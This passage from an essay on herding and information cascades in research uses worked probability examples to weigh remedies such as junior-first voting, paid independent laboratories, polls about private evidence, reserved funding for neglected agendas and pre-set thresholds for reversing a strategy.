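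Collecting views before a meeting cannot restore independence that people have already lost. Researchers who have read the same essays, or asked the same AI assistant, will bring similar answers even if they write them down in secret. Collecting views first also delays the correction of simple mistakes. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a continuing debate over whether seeing other people's answers makes crowds more or less accurate. Agranov and colleagues found in their experiment that seeing those answers can help when everyone has the same evidence.

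### Letting juniors speak first

When a group can't vote secretly, its junior members can vote before its senior ones, as in the Sanhedrin, so that a leader's opinion doesn't override the juniors' own evidence. On the earnings-forecasting site Estimize, herding had the most impact when influential users forecast early, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business.

The rule's benefit depends on how much better informed the leader is. In the earlier example, the leader's test was 71 per cent reliable and everyone else's was 70 per cent. When the leader chooses first, late laboratories are right 71 per cent of the time. When it chooses second, it follows its own test, so the laboratories after it learn the results of two tests, and late ones are right about 81 per cent of the time.

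If the leader's test is 90 per cent reliable, however, changing the order does not help late laboratories. They will follow the leader even if the laboratory before it chose differently, so they are right 90 per cent of the time in either order. The only difference is that the laboratory that now goes first is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 90.

Having juniors speak first also does little to keep their views independent when they are worried about their reputations. If they already know what the senior person thinks, they can agree in advance.

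### Five laboratories that follow their own tests

A field can also arrange for some of its members to ignore what others have chosen. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2000) studied the effects of making some people, whom economists call guinea pigs, decide early. Their choices reveal their private signals, which benefits everyone who decides later.

The table shows what happens in the binary model when tests are 70 per cent reliable and the first five laboratories must follow their own results. In both cases, a laboratory that is free to choose tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced.

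| Order of choosing | Free to copy from the start | First five must follow their own tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Second | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Third | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Fourth | 74.2% | 70.0% |
| Fifth | 75.1% | 70.0% |
| Sixth | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| Seventh | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Very late | 75.3% | 86.0% |

The third, fourth and fifth laboratories each lose four or five percentage points of accuracy, while every laboratory from the sixth onwards gains at least eight. The net effect is slightly negative in a field of six laboratories and slightly positive in a field of seven. With 20 laboratories, the expected number of correct choices rises from 14.9 to 16.4.

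These gains depend partly on the coin tosses, which waste information. If laboratories with balanced evidence always followed their own tests, late laboratories that were free to copy would already be right 84.5 per cent of the time. Requiring five early laboratories to follow their own tests would raise this to 90 per cent, but those five would lose more accuracy, and the field would need 12 laboratories for the later gains to offset the loss. Publishing every result would be better, because the early laboratories would lose no accuracy.

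Laboratories have no reason to volunteer to test the majority view and act on their own results, so a funder should pay them to do both, whatever they find. If the funder rewards disagreement, even laboratories whose tests support the majority will disagree, and other researchers will learn nothing from their choices.

Saying openly who is acting independently also helps. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied a sequence in which some people follow only their own signals but nobody knows which ones. They proved that wrong cascades eventually break if the chance that a person follows only their own signal is inversely proportional to their place in the sequence. The number of such people then grows only logarithmically with the size of the group.

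That is a small number, but it is a large share of a small field. By their formula, when signals are 70 per cent reliable, about 58 of the first 100 people should follow only their own signals, and about 112 of the first 1,000. The formula minimises errors in very long sequences, so it is a poor guide for a few dozen organisations, but it does show how much more independence a field needs when nobody can tell independent choices from copied ones.

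Peres and colleagues point out that in a similar model by Bernardo and Welch, wrong cascades could last forever if overconfident people still gave some weight to their predecessors. The group was certain to learn the truth only if it included people who ignored their predecessors completely.

### Should researchers withhold weak results?

Smirnov and Starkov (2024) argue in *Designing Social Learning* that publishing everything is not always best. In their model, customers buy a product only if they expect to benefit, but write reviews to help later customers. Smirnov and Starkov suggest that researchers are in a similar position when they decide whether to work on a question and what to report about it.

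Suppose a method costs a laboratory 1 point to try and is worth 3 points if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A laboratory will try it only if it thinks the chance of success is at least one in three. The first laboratory to try it then estimates that chance at 32 per cent. If it reports this, nobody else will try the method and the research will stop.

A second attempt would lose 0.04 points on average. But if it gave a correct verdict 70 per cent of the time, it would be worth about 0.24 points to a third laboratory, which would go ahead only after a success. The first laboratory would therefore like the second to try. It can't exaggerate to persuade the second, because the others would learn to discount what it said.

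Smirnov and Starkov show that the best policy is to report very good and very bad experiences exactly, and to give the same vague report for everything near the borderline. The vague report covers estimates above and below one in three that average exactly one in three, which is just enough to persuade the next laboratory to try. Blurring a narrow range of results always does more good than harm. The benefit is proportional to the width of the range, but the harm is proportional to its square, because mistakes about borderline cases are both small and rare.

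They conclude that researchers should suppress mildly negative results that would discourage work on a socially important question. This would be risky advice for AI safety. In the model, a field can get stuck only by stopping too early, because every further attempt produces another public report. Research on sparse autoencoders had the opposite problem for a time, when more researchers joined without anyone testing whether the tool was useful, and mildly negative results would have been valuable.

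The policy also depends on reviewers sticking to a shared convention. Smirnov and Starkov find that without one, reports of all kinds become vague, including those about very good and very bad experiences. A funder can avoid the problem by publishing the 32 per cent estimate and paying the second laboratory slightly more than 0.04 points to run the experiment anyway. The field then keeps the evidence and still gets the extra experiment.

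### Anonymous polls

An anonymous poll can reveal the doubts of people who copy others to protect their reputations, but people in an informational cascade are not hiding doubts.

Suppose 20 laboratories have all adopted a method, although it failed the test in 13 of them and passed in only seven. If a poll asks whether adopting the method is the best choice, all 20 will sincerely answer yes, whether or not they give their names. If it asks whether the method passed their own test, 13 will answer no, and anyone who sees the results will put the chance that the method is worthwhile below 1 per cent. A poll can therefore counter a cascade by asking about private signals, even if the answers are signed, but only if the laboratories ran the test.

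Anonymous polls can also create false confidence. If most of 200 respondents are repeating the same few forecasters, the result still looks like 200 independent opinions. Asking respondents whom they rely on, as in Clarke's survey, makes the result easier to interpret.

### Judging reasoning and protecting dissenters

A funder can reduce reputational herding by judging how well a laboratory reasoned instead of whether it was right. In an earlier example, Ben made an investment that he expected to lose money, because his employers would notice only whether he was right, not how much was at stake. An employer who read his reasoning would give him credit for declining the investment, even if the project then succeeded.

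Judging researchers by the quality of their reasoning suits research because results may take years, and a funder that waits for them has to judge in the meantime by agreement with others. However, the funder must be able to recognise good reasoning, and familiar arguments are easier to follow than new ones. A funder that mistakes familiarity for quality will favour conformity again. Ignoring outcomes altogether would also protect people who argue well but are usually wrong.

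Some people need protection as well as fair judgement, such as the young fund managers whose employers penalised them for unusual portfolios. A long-term post with secure funding would remove that penalty and also help people who fear punishment for their opinions.

A post meant to protect independent judgment has to last until the results are known. If an agenda takes five years to prove itself, a researcher on a two-year contract will come up for renewal when the reviewers know only that the researcher disagreed with the majority. The post should also leave its holder free to agree with the majority. If a laboratory appoints someone to argue against its plans, colleagues will expect objections whatever that person has found, and may ignore them.

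The support for these two remedies is indirect. The fund managers' careers show that employers punished unusual choices, but not what would have happened if employers had stopped. Job security would not make everyone candid, since people with permanent jobs still care what their colleagues think. Some might use their freedom for anti-herding, which means deliberately departing from the majority view.

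### Reserving money for unpopular agendas

A funder can set aside part of its budget for research agendas that most of the field has abandoned or never tried. This counters cascades by producing evidence that nobody would otherwise collect, and it counters reputational herding by paying people for work that might harm their standing.

It would also help the laboratories in Zollman's model. In the earlier example, the old method worked half the time, and ten laboratories dropped a new method after five unlucky trials left it with four successes in ten. If the new method really works 60 per cent of the time and a funder pays two of the laboratories to run 50 more trials each, there is about a 96 per cent chance that its combined success rate will rise above one half and all ten laboratories will return to it.

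On the evidence available at the time, the funder should expect those 100 trials to produce about ten fewer successes than the alternative would. If the method is as good as the example assumes, the field will make up that loss within 100 further trials of it. If the method is worse, the trials will only confirm that. Most abandoned agendas probably deserved to be abandoned, so the reserve should be a small part of the budget and should favour agendas that a modest experiment could revive.

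Applicants will also try to present popular work as neglected. A funder could check how many groups are already doing something similar, but its own grants may have made the topic popular. A reserve for neglected work may therefore contain much the same ideas as the main agenda if the same staff choose both. Separate funders, or at least separate decision-makers, would make the reserve more useful.

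### Deciding in advance what would reverse a pivot

When 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AGI, it said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course again. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely path of AI, but did not say what evidence would be enough to change course.

One reader asked 80,000 Hours to promise that it would return to its broader work if annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader wanted to reassure people working on other problems that its change of focus was reversible.

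An organisation can publish beforehand the threshold of evidence that would make it abandon a strategy. This helps against a cascade because it ties the next decision to evidence instead of to what other organisations are doing. It also helps when people worry about their reputations, because abandoning the strategy looks less like an admission of failure and keeping it after the threshold has passed becomes harder to defend.

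A threshold can fail if the indicator is unreliable. Suppose 80,000 Hours had promised to reverse its decision once the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved later than 2032. The forecast had moved past that date by January 2026, while AI agents were already leading many people to expect AGI sooner. The organisation would have had to abandon its strategy and probably resume it within months. It would have been safer to require the forecast to stay past the threshold for some time, or to promise a public review instead of an automatic reversal.

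If many organisations promised to act on the same indicator, those promises could cause them all to change their plans at the same time. For example, ten groups that tied their plans to METR's measure of task length would all change them on the same day, and an error in the measure would mislead all of them. They could reduce that risk by choosing different indicators and publishing their choices before the results arrive.
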